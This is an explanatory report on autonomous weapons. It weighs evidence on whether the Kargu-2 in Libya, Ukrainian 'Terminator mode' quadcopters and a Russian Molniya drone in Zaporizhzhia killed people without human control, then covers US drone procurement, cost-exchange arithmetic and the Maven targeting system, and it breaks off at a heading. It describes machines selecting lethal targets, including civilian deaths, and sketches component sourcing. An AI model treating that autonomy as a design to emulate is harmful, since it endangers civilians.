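Russia also lets amateurs experiment first. In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) describes how civilian engineers and volunteers develop drones in garage-like workshops. If a drone works at the front, the state pays to standardise and mass-produce it. The Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, began this way. Private drone schools speed up this process by adding new models to their courses at once and passing pilots' complaints back to the engineers.

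Russia seems to have gone further than Ukraine in using drones that search for their own targets. Ukrainian technicians who examined Russian V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. V2Us have flown through heavy jamming, picked out targets and followed each other by coloured or patterned markings on their airframes. Bondar concludes that the V2U is "likely" a fully autonomous weapon and that Russia kept using it even though it hurt civilians. An OECD incident database entry, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), reports that V2Us attacked groups of people at markets, but it is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence by itself.

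The parts come mostly from ordinary electronics markets. US-based companies made more than half of the 705 components useful for AI that investigators recovered from Russian drones, including 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Both figures can be true because the 60 per cent covers parts shipped through China, whoever made them.

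One of these components is the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that the American company Nvidia makes and sells for a few hundred dollars. It costs several times as much as a TFL-1 module but is still cheap for a weapon. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but says it cannot trace every unit that passes through resellers. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile with markings that dated it to March 2025, three years into the Western export restrictions.

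### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first widely reported case of a drone attacking people on its own comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo. Its report lists weapons that foreign governments had sent to the two sides in Libya's civil war. One was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target and explodes, made by the Turkish state company STM. Turkey gave it to the forces of the Government of National Accord, which drove the army of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar away from Tripoli in the spring of 2020.

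The famous two-sentence passage says that piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops and "remotely engaged" them. It adds that the autonomous systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

Neither sentence says that a Kargu-2 chose and killed anyone. The word "or" leaves it unclear which drones made which attacks. "Remotely engaged" usually describes a weapon that a person operates over a data link, and a weapon that doesn't require a link may still have had one at the time.

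The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but grammatically the phrase refers to Pantsir air-defence vehicles, which the United Arab Emirates had supplied to Haftar. A June 2021 article in *The Verge*, otherwise one of the more careful ones, took it to mean Haftar's troops. Rešlová reprints the article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, part of a casebook for law students.

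Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and other outlets put it in March 2020. The Libyan prime minister announced the offensive on 27 March, but the panel says the pursuit came later, and its list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2.

The same list includes a Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives on radars, which the panel had identified on 6 April. The Harpy certainly chooses its own targets, and it had apparently reached Libya too, but the Kargu-2 made the headlines. Zak Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, gave *The Verge* a good reason to worry more about the Kargu-2. He said that a child walking down the street does not carry a powerful radar, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

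Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report the passage, according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Other outlets soon followed, presenting the possible attack as a probable killing. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) says in its headline only that the drone "Was Used In Combat", but its opening says that "until recently" nobody had reported autonomous drones killing fighters, which suggests that somebody now had. *The Verge* quotes another headline saying that the age of autonomous killer robots "May Already Be Here". Al-Monitor more accurately noted that the panel had not specified whether anyone died.

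STM denied the story. According to EurAsian Times, the company's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told reporters that the drone attacks only when an operator presses a button. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) also reported the denial. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also includes criticism of the allegation for relying on sources whose names the panel kept confidential.

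These denials are not strong evidence. STM's marketing had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that could deal with vehicles and people. A company has reason to exaggerate what its drone can do in a brochure and to play it down when the United Nations is investigating. Demir was answering a report that accused Turkey of breaking an arms embargo.

The experts disagreed as well. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but saw no proof that it had. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to tell which weapon killed whom. McDonald's position is stronger because the panel published no evidence from wreckage, software or video showing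 how the Kargu-2 picked a target.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) calls the argument about whether this was the first death caused by an autonomous weapon misguided. Its author, the law professor Hitoshi Nasu, thinks the important question is whether the drone could obey the law of war. Commanders can largely avoid the problem of telling soldiers from civilians by sending the drone only where they expect no civilians. But the people in the panel's account were retreating, and some may have been wounded or trying to surrender. The law forbids attacking people in either condition. Nasu doubts that image recognition could reliably detect that someone is unconscious or has an internal injury. He writes that using a drone while knowing it cannot spare such people might amount to an order to take no prisoners, which would be a serious charge even if the drone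 had killed nobody.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In the Ukrainian test, unlike the Libyan case, someone connected with the weapon has said that it killed people. On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Its title stated the claim without qualification, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Kokhanovskyy had spoken at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) identifies him as chief executive of Aero Center.

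He said about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew several kilometres to an area people had chosen, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

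People therefore chose the place and time of the attack, while the software selected the soldiers and the truck as targets. If the account is true, these drones were autonomous weapons under both the American and Red Cross definitions. Their target description also seems to have been extremely broad. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw, and he did not mention any way for them to recognise a wounded man or a surrender. There may have been few civilians on that part of the front, but Nasu's objection to hunting retreating troops also applies here.

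The evidence for the deaths is indirect because nobody watched the drones strike. The later flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what had hit them, and artillery and other drones were killing people in the area every day. The timing is also a little odd, because SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits 2023 better than mid-2024, when Russia was the side attacking Chasiv Yar. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a local counterattack, or a reporter may have misunderstood him.

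In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako repeatedly qualifies the claim with "if confirmed". He points out that it comes from one man and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably will not. Two other accounts call the killings confirmed but add no new information. *Line Crossed?* (2026), in the same journal, says that a manufacturer "has confirmed" them, although the claim was his to begin with. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, another database entry labelled as AI-generated, calls the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI causing deaths in combat.

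Kokhanovskyy also had an interest in telling this story. He is building a battery of 64 drones that intercept other drones, with a person needed only at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to change its rule on autonomous targeting. A story about drones that kill everything in an area makes his technology seem powerful and the rule outdated. But he was admitting to a test that many people would condemn and that his government had kept quiet about for two years, so he is less likely to have made the story up entirely.

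He said the ten drones left "everything dead", but by his own figures they hit two soldiers and one truck. At least seven of them therefore missed, found nothing or hit something that nobody has mentioned. Ten piloted drones with a hit rate of 80 per cent would hit eight targets, though the comparison is rough because there may have been very little in the area to hit. One of the academics who commented to *New Scientist* inferred that the army had learned from the test to keep humans in the loop, since it did not repeat the experiment. The government's rule might equally explain why the army did not repeat it.

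### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 has the best evidence of the three. A Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August the *New York Times* reported that the drone had probably chosen its final target itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes in detail the newspaper's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators.

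The investigators concluded that Russian crews had set the drone's course for the petrol station and that its software was then supposed to select a target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone flew in a group of about six Molniyas, none of which was sending radio signals. Similar drones from the attacks on Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for sending video to a pilot or receiving commands. They carried a Jetson Orin computer with unencrypted memory, so experts could view the terrain images the drones used to navigate and code showing which kinds of object they had been trained to recognise and attack.

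Some of this evidence predates the deaths, so it was not an attempt to explain them away. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian defence minister, announced that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had attacked an important site. He called it a bad sign and said that the V2U had the same design (InternetUA, *Це поганий знак*, 2026). Two days later, Kostenko reported him as saying that Russia was now using these drones on a large scale at Zaporizhzhia (*Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, 2026).

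The evidence has gaps. The Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, which had failed to explode, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Ukraine is also a party to the war and wants tighter controls on the sale of chips to Russia. Nvidia, which has no such motive, confirmed from the photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but this does not prove what the software did. A missing antenna shows that no pilot was flying the drone by radio, but a drone without an antenna could also fly to fixed coordinates. The conclusion that this drone would search for propane tanks depends on the code, which Ukrainian experts have described but apparently not published.

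The drone did not reach the tanks; according to The Insider, it failed to clear a building near the station and exploded there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the people it killed were sheltering nearby. So even if the Ukrainian reconstruction is correct, the drone did not select these three people as targets. It was probably looking for a tank, and they died because it flew badly. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building, but one who could see only static might have hit it too.

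The drone also may not have been an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. If its crew chose that petrol station as the target and the software only picked the most explosive part of it, much as a missile might aim for a ship's engine room, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous. If the crew gave it an area with a petrol station in it and told it to attack any propane tank, it was autonomous. The published accounts mention both a specific station and a category of target that the software was trained to recognise, so it could be either. The V2U, which seems to search for targets over wider areas, is a clearer example of an autonomous weapon.

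Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer, thinks the case exposes a gap in the law, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent and the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Intent is hard to prove when a drone picks a bad target that its crew could not foresee. But Zaporizhzhia is a weak example, because the planners sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, hoping to set off its propane. If the station served no military purpose, they had chosen a civilian target before the drone took off, and the drone's software does not excuse them.

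The case also weakens a common worry that autonomous attacks will be hard to investigate. Kallenborn had said after Libya that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself "will look exactly like" one with a pilot. Mako likewise warns that drones without a data link leave no operator's logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned a good deal because several drones landed almost intact with readable memories. They may not recover such evidence again. The Ukrainian TFL-1 has cryptographic protection, according to UAS Vision, and Russian engineers can presumably add it to their drones.

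### Which killing was the first

Reporters described all these events as some kind of first, but the first what varied.

| Event | What people called it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, spring 2020 | Perhaps the first time a drone hunted people by itself | The Kargu-2 was there and may have chosen targets; no death traceable to it |
| Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | The first soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones | One supplier's account, with deaths inferred from later flights |
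| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | The first deaths from a Russian drone with no human in the loop | Three certain deaths; software probably aiming at propane tanks |

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) gives the version in the last row and attributes it to experts. The Insider quotes Bondar making a narrower claim, that the strike was the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian deaths. But she had written in April that the V2U had already caused civilian casualties. Her two statements are compatible if the earlier victims survived, or if nobody could document how they died.

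An autonomous weapon had arguably killed someone long before any of these cases. In April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. No person had chosen the aircraft as a target, though somebody could in theory have aborted the missile. The press did not treat this as the start of an age of killer robots, probably because it looked like an accident with a familiar weapon. The Libyan case looked new because it involved AI and a small drone chasing men on foot.

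### A film's name on a weapon

In June 2026 the arms maker himself, rather than journalists, brought the Terminator into the story. Tom's Hardware and SOFX both quoted his word "Terminator" in their headlines, although they could have chosen other words of his. *New Scientist* did not mention the film in its title.

Kokhanovskyy probably chose the name because its two words make clear to soldiers and reporters that the drone will kill without human approval, and because it is far easier to remember than "autonomous target selection". It also works as a boast. Critics of these weapons see the Terminator as a warning about machines that nobody can stop, but for a company selling drones to an army under attack, a machine that is hard to stop is a good product. Soldiers and engineers have borrowed from the films before. Nasu mentions that the US National Security Agency gave the name SKYNET to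 a project that used machine learning to pick out possible targets, partly from the way they used their phones.

The name "Terminator mode" fits the test in some ways. Like the film's machine, the quadcopters attacked whoever matched a description, and nobody could call them back. But that was because they had no radio link, not because they resisted. A person switched the mode on, and the quadcopters had no purpose of their own and could each attack only once.

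dev.ua's *Autonomous Russian AI drone with NVIDIA chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhia* quotes Colonel Serhiy Minayev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences: "In a few years we will live like in the movie 'Terminator'." He added that he was not joking, because machines were making the decisions about strikes. His alarm is understandable, since jamming does not work against a drone with no radio and his gunners have to shoot each one down. The drone that killed the three civilians had flown into a building, so it is closer to ED-209 in *RoboCop*, which kills through a malfunction, than to the Terminator.

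Mako argues that even disputed or misunderstood claims can change what armies buy and what diplomats say before anyone has established the facts. The Libyan passage changed at least what diplomats said. Within months of the panel's report, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had published the argument that the strike should push governments to settle their definitions. In November 2026 Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued for a treaty, citing the Bakhmut test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as proof that machines were already killing on their own. Reporters had read the panel's two sentences and inferred a death that the text did not state, so films were not the source of the misunderstanding.

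## American purchases of autonomous drones

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed systems within two years. By the deadline, troops had received hundreds. The Pentagon has since asked Congress for about fifty times as much money and proposed a military command for autonomous warfare. The number of drones on order has grown much faster than the range of decisions they make, and a person still chooses the targets for most of them.

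### What Replicator delivered

Hicks called her programme Replicator because she wanted a way of buying new technology that the Pentagon could replicate for other kinds of weapon, according to Aditi Kumar, who helped run it. Kumar gave this explanation in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a public discussion with former managers. The name also sounds like science fiction, and *Star Trek* has a machine called a replicator, which makes objects on request.

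Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator drone programme in 2023, mainly to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that the drones were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them. An enemy would find many cheap drones harder to destroy than a few expensive ones, and might have to use costly missiles to stop them. The programme was small. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in fiscal year 2023, received $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025.

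Officials kept much of what they were buying secret. They confirmed two loitering munitions, AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600, and two reconnaissance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. They also chose drone boats and, reportedly, an uncrewed Anduril submarine called Dive-LD. Seven companies were to supply software to control the machines.

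The exact number of drones delivered through Replicator is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). T.S. Allen, who had managed the first phase, told Brookings that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract, and called this "sort of mission accomplished". That assessment is generous, because Hicks had promised to put the drones in troops' hands. Allen also said that an Army brigade commander who had started with no modern drones told Allen's office that the Replicator drones were among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought that land forces probably needed ten times as many drones as Replicator had delivered.

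Officials still in office said less. In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that, after the deadline, a defense official described a "successful transition" to the armed services but would not discuss numbers or cost.

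Jake Steckler, a researcher and former Army aviation officer, interviewed two officials involved in Replicator, and both blamed bureaucracy for much of the shortfall. Hicks had wanted to avoid creating "new bureaucracy", so the old bureaucracy stayed in charge. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, explains that the money came through the armed services, which insisted on their existing forms of contract. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of its officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition.

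Kumar defends the arrangement because she thinks the services would have learned nothing if a small outside office had bought everything itself. She says Replicator deliberately bet on new companies that might not reach full production in two years. Steckler attributes part of the low output to America's depleted industrial base. Most of the drones that did arrive were Switchblades, which had struggled in Ukraine.

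### A manager, then a command

In December 2025 the Army announced a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in June 2026 Hegseth ordered the appointment of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, who would report directly to the top of the department. A Pentagon memo that autumn described the counter-drone task force as part of the new manager's office, but Vincent reports that a corrected version in November removed the statement.

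In a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By Peniston's count in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command directs forces from several services in operations, but the services normally buy the equipment. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command would have "service-like authorities" and quotes Hegseth as saying it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". The people who use the drones would therefore have more say in buying them.

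According to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026), the Senate committee's defence bill already provided for a robot warfare command led by a four-star general, so the idea was not only Hegseth's. Congress has not yet passed the legislation needed to create the command.

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out a timetable in a memo of 30 November (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They plan to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and reach "initial operational capability", when the command can begin limited work, by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not act, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as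 necessary". Doing so could probably give the team more staff and influence, but he cannot delegate powers that only Congress can grant.

### Requests and appropriations

The largest figures in news reports are requests, and Congress seems unlikely to grant them in full.

| Amount | What it would pay for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | The Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" request for fiscal year 2027 | Congress has not passed a final budget |
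| About $50 billion | Extra one-time money for autonomous and robotic systems | Depends on a bill that has stalled |
| $6.2 billion | Drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's draft spending bill | Not yet law |

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down the first figure, which totals $53.6 billion. Of this, $16.9 billion is for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. Only $4.5 billion, or 8 per cent, is for "collaborative autonomy". Oliverio treats the extra $50 billion as separate, though it is unclear from the budget request whether the two sums overlap. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $74 billion for drones and counter-drone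 technology, which evidently includes more programmes.

The extra money was to come through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. President Trump wanted $350 billion for the military this way. Mesa (2026) found in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that the main resistance came from within his own party. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that such a bill was probably "off the table". The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

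The Senate's $6.2 billion is about 12 per cent of the Drone Dominance request, although the two may not cover the same things. The Senate's figure includes an additional $3 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomy and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force. Hegseth describes the $50 billion as a one-time investment, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues for steady annual increases because "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not produce lasting progress. Manufacturers deciding whether to add production lines would probably also prefer steady increases.

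### What the drones do by themselves

"Autonomous" can mean flying, navigating, coordinating with other drones or recognising targets, and a drone that does one of these well may not do the others at all. The third drone in the table, LUCAS, came from a separate programme. SpektreWorks, a small American company, based it on Iran's Shahed attack drone.

| Drone | What it does by itself | What a person does |
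|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Flies to an area, circles, and follows a marked target as it dives | Watches the video, chooses the target and can call off the attack |
| Ghost-X | Flies between set points and keeps its camera on an object | Plans the flight and decides what to do about what the camera shows |
| LUCAS, in its basic form | Flies a long route to a chosen place | Chooses the place before launch |

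The two armed drones are semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition when used in these ways, because a person has selected the target. The Ghost-X is unarmed. All three can fly without a pilot steering them, a useful ability that engineers in the 1980s could have foreseen.

Steckler finds that target-recognition software can identify familiar types of military equipment reasonably well, but the best versions that fit on a small device perform about 30 per cent worse than those in a laboratory. More sophisticated models might be able to interpret what is happening in a scene, but they run too slowly on a drone to be used in combat. Enemies can also deceive such software, as US Marines once did when they got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

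Coordination between drones is at an even earlier stage. In a true swarm, the drones would divide the work among themselves, which the Congressional Research Service thinks would probably require further advances in AI or communications. Replicator's managers spent heavily on coordination because, as Kumar pointed out, thousands of drones are not much help to a commander who has to direct each one. In Ukraine, swarms still have at least one pilot. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

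### A cheap drone against an expensive missile

West and Strasiser's memo gives the new command the task of "winning the cost exchange". The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender spends to stop a weapon with what the attacker spent on it. A LUCAS costs roughly $35,000, by the figure usually quoted, and the newest Patriot interceptor about $4 million. If a battery fires one missile at each drone, the ratio is

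$4,000,000 / $35,000 ≈ 114.

A hundred drones would cost $3.5 million, and firing one missile at each would cost $400 million. The defender therefore spends about $114 for every dollar the attacker spends, or about $229 if the crew fires two missiles at each drone to be surer of a hit.

The United States can be on either side of this calculation, since SpektreWorks copied its drone from Iran's Shahed. Mesa cites congressional researchers, who found that the war with Iran left "strategic inventory shortfalls" in American munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee has put $32 billion for additional defensive interceptors into the draft bill, which also has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems.

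The ratio of the missile's price to the drone's leaves out the value of what the missile protects. If a drone has an even chance of destroying a $300 million radar, letting it through costs $150 million on average, so a $4 million missile is worth firing. The more serious danger is running out of missiles, which take much longer to build than drones.

Suppose that a cheap interceptor costs $15,000 and hits 60 per cent of the time. A defender who keeps launching until one hits will use 1.67 on average (1/0.6), so destroying a drone costs about $25,000, less than the drone itself. But the interceptor has to find and catch a small flying target, often with little time for a person to help. Cheap autonomous weapons may therefore be most useful for defence against drones, just as Phalanx was most useful for defence against missiles.

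### How buying shapes the machine

A drone's price limits what it can perceive. The Army's 340,000 drones will cost about $2,900 each on average, compared with roughly $100,000 for the Switchblade and under $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine. Better cameras, more sensors and faster processors add weight, use power and cost money, which matters more on a drone meant to explode than on a large aircraft. An army buying in bulk therefore wants something much simpler than the killer robots in films, which are usually the most advanced machines their makers can build. A guidance module at $300, the price Steckler gives, would add about a tenth to the cost of one of the Army's drones, so it makes sense to buy software for the final dive and leave the choice of target to the pilot.

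Jamming pushes buyers toward more autonomy, as it has in Ukraine, where American drones did badly at first. One form of autonomy, navigation by camera, needs no satellite signal, but it works best at high altitude, where software can compare the ground with satellite images. It is hardest to provide for small attack drones, which need it most but fly low and have no equivalent map.

Because production capacity is limited, buyers favour designs that factories can already make. Kumar said Replicator chose the Switchblade partly because it was ready for larger production, although she recalled that AeroVironment was still making it in single digits. At Ukraine's rate of roughly 9,000 drones a day, the Army's two-year purchase would last about 38 days. American manufacturers cannot use cheap Chinese components in weapons, and one told Steckler that building drones in the United States was "literally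 100 times more expensive". Makers of drone boats also compete for engines with builders of AI data centres, who use the same engines in generators.

LUCAS shows that a simple design can avoid some of these problems. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. The company benefited from adapting a drone that had already worked in two wars.

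Buying quickly can also mean testing less. At an Army conference in October 2026, Hegseth asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away", according to Oliverio. In November he ordered them to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to a memo that Vincent saw. Officials do not have to make a similar record when they approve a bad weapon too quickly. Steckler wants to modernise testing instead of cutting it, partly because soldiers will not use machines they do not trust. Target recognition needs the most testing, so a buyer in a hurry has to leave that feature out or risk mistakes like those of the Patriot.

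The services also shape drones to fit the forces they already have. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache attack helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow, to scout for the pilots and mark their targets. Some units found the Shadow so unhelpful that they left it at home when they went to war, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre opposed a larger drone fleet because "you start taking away from manned platforms."

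The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to overcome such habits, but the services will keep much of their influence. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command. The Senate Appropriations Committee has also spread its drone money across the services, reasoning that this will keep drones a priority for all of them, but it could equally bring back the problem that slowed Replicator.

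### Autonomy as a signal

American officials now use "autonomous" for almost everything in these programmes. The Autonomous Warfare Command would handle drones that people fly by remote control, and the Army describes its 340,000 purchases only as small "unmanned" aircraft. Bareis and Bächle offer an explanation in their analysis of American and Chinese military policy papers published up to 2022. They argue that both governments write about autonomous weapons partly to tell citizens that their country is strong and advanced, and to warn rivals not to test it.

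A Chinese government plan of 2017 called for a "first-mover advantage" in AI. The next year in Geneva, Chinese diplomats defined autonomous weapons to include only machines that cannot be stopped and that learn by themselves, "in a way exceeding human expectations". Bareis and Bächle think this combination serves China well, because it can advertise its ambition in AI and support limits on a machine that nobody has while still developing weapons that are feasible to build.

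On the American side, they cite a 2015 strategy in which the Pentagon feared losing its "technological overmatch", and later papers that presented AI as a remedy. Some of their evidence is weaker. They emphasize that a briefing for Congress first warned of autonomous weapons in the hands of "potential U.S. adversaries" and later changed this to "U.S. competitors", a change they interpret as carefully orchestrated. But the Congressional Research Service, which wrote the briefing, advises legislators and does not set policy, and an analyst may simply have updated the wording.

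Their general point still explains why exaggeration is tempting. An enemy who believes in American swarms has to prepare for them, whether or not they work. Large promises also help officials get money from Congress and companies get it from investors, who put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025.

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, argues that an arsenal of AI weapons could prevent a third world war, as Steckler notes. Luckey may well believe this theory of deterrence, but it is also very good advertising, because it presents a large order for Anduril's products as a way of keeping the peace without committing the company to any particular level of autonomy. Hegseth has since chosen Luckey, with Elon Musk and the politician Newt Gingrich, to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Unlike the novelists whom the French ministry hired to imagine its future wars, Luckey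 has a commercial interest in the subject, because his company makes the weapons.

Hegseth named Project Agincourt after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with cheap longbows defeated French knights in armour. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention France's eventual victory in the war. The comparison suits Ukraine's skilled drone pilots much better than it suits autonomous weapons, because archers needed years of practice to use a longbow well.

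Supporters of these programmes can reply that the bold claims describe real plans. The Pentagon has signed contracts, set dates and sent LUCAS into combat. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was prepared to give up some "exquisite" weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones. Officials who only wanted to impress China would not need to start a fight with the services and their suppliers over those weapons. Replicator's missed deadline does not show that the programme was a pretence.

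This reply is convincing about the number of drones but less so about their independence. Hegseth expects the Pentagon to have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and eventually millions. But the same officials are creating careers for robotics specialists, and the Army wants warrant officers to teach soldiers to use the drones. Ukraine's pilots have also shown that a military can use drones in large numbers without letting them choose their own targets. Launching thousands at once would require software to control far more of what the drones do, and some planners evidently want that. Outsiders cannot tell how close the planners are to this goal, because the Pentagon does not publish even the number of weapons it has put through senior review.

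## Maven and the dispute over Anthropic's contract

Maven is a Pentagon AI system that gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors and marks possible military targets for staff, who decide what to attack. It is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons itself. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had broken with the AI company Anthropic over a contract clause on autonomous warfare the day before the war began. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time.

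### From a picture to a strike order

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to get software that could pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because American drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the early image recognition, but in 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which staff use today. Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By September 2026, Defense One was describing Maven in a headline as "becoming the Pentagon's everything app".

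Suppose a satellite photographs an airfield, and image-recognition software marks one shape as a probable missile launcher. Maven puts the mark on a map with other information about the place, such as radio signals or drone video. An analyst who agrees with the identification nominates the launcher as a target. Maven can then suggest which aircraft, missile or gun to use. Other staff estimate the danger to civilians and check the no-strike list, a register of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A commander approves the strike, often with a lawyer's advice, and a crew carries it out. How senior the commander must be depends on the target and the expected harm to civilians.

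Maven's main attraction is speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, reports that about 20 soldiers using Maven could do the work of a targeting staff of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since then.

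### The school in Minab

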